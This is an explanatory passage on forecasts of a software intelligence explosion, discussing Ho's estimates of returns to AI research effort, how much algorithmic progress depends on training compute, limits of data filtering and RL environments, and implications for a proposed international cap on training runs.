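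Some forecasters think automated research could lead to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster without more computing power. In Ho's account, this depends on a number r, where doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1. Ho thinks they use too low a rate of past progress, which would make r too low, but also attribute to research gains that came from scaling up training compute, which would make r too high.

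The second correction could be large. Forethought cites an estimate from the work behind *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025. With training compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been only 155-fold. This suggests that software progress would slow a lot if training compute stopped growing.

Ho suggests that progress in data might avoid this limit, and that better reinforcement learning environments alone might be enough for an explosion. He doesn't know how far this could go, and he notes that data gains may depend on scale too.

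For curation, holding compute fixed helps, because filters lose their value when runs need more text than is available. But the 1/f limit still applies. Automated researchers might quickly find a nearly perfect selection for a given size of run, and then there would be little left to gain, while an explosion needs continuing returns. Model-written text doesn't run out in the same way, but producing it takes compute that the lab could use for training or experiments. New environments are the best candidate for lasting gains at fixed compute, but their returns are the hardest to estimate because labs publish little about post-training.

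These differences also matter for limits on the size of training runs. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap runs at 10^24 FLOP. Because the proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, it would also restrict research. Forethought argues that if most past gains depended on growing compute, a cap would work better than that rate suggests. Gains from filtering are an exception. They are largest in runs that are small compared with the supply of text, so a cap would leave them available, up to the limit of what filtering can achieve.
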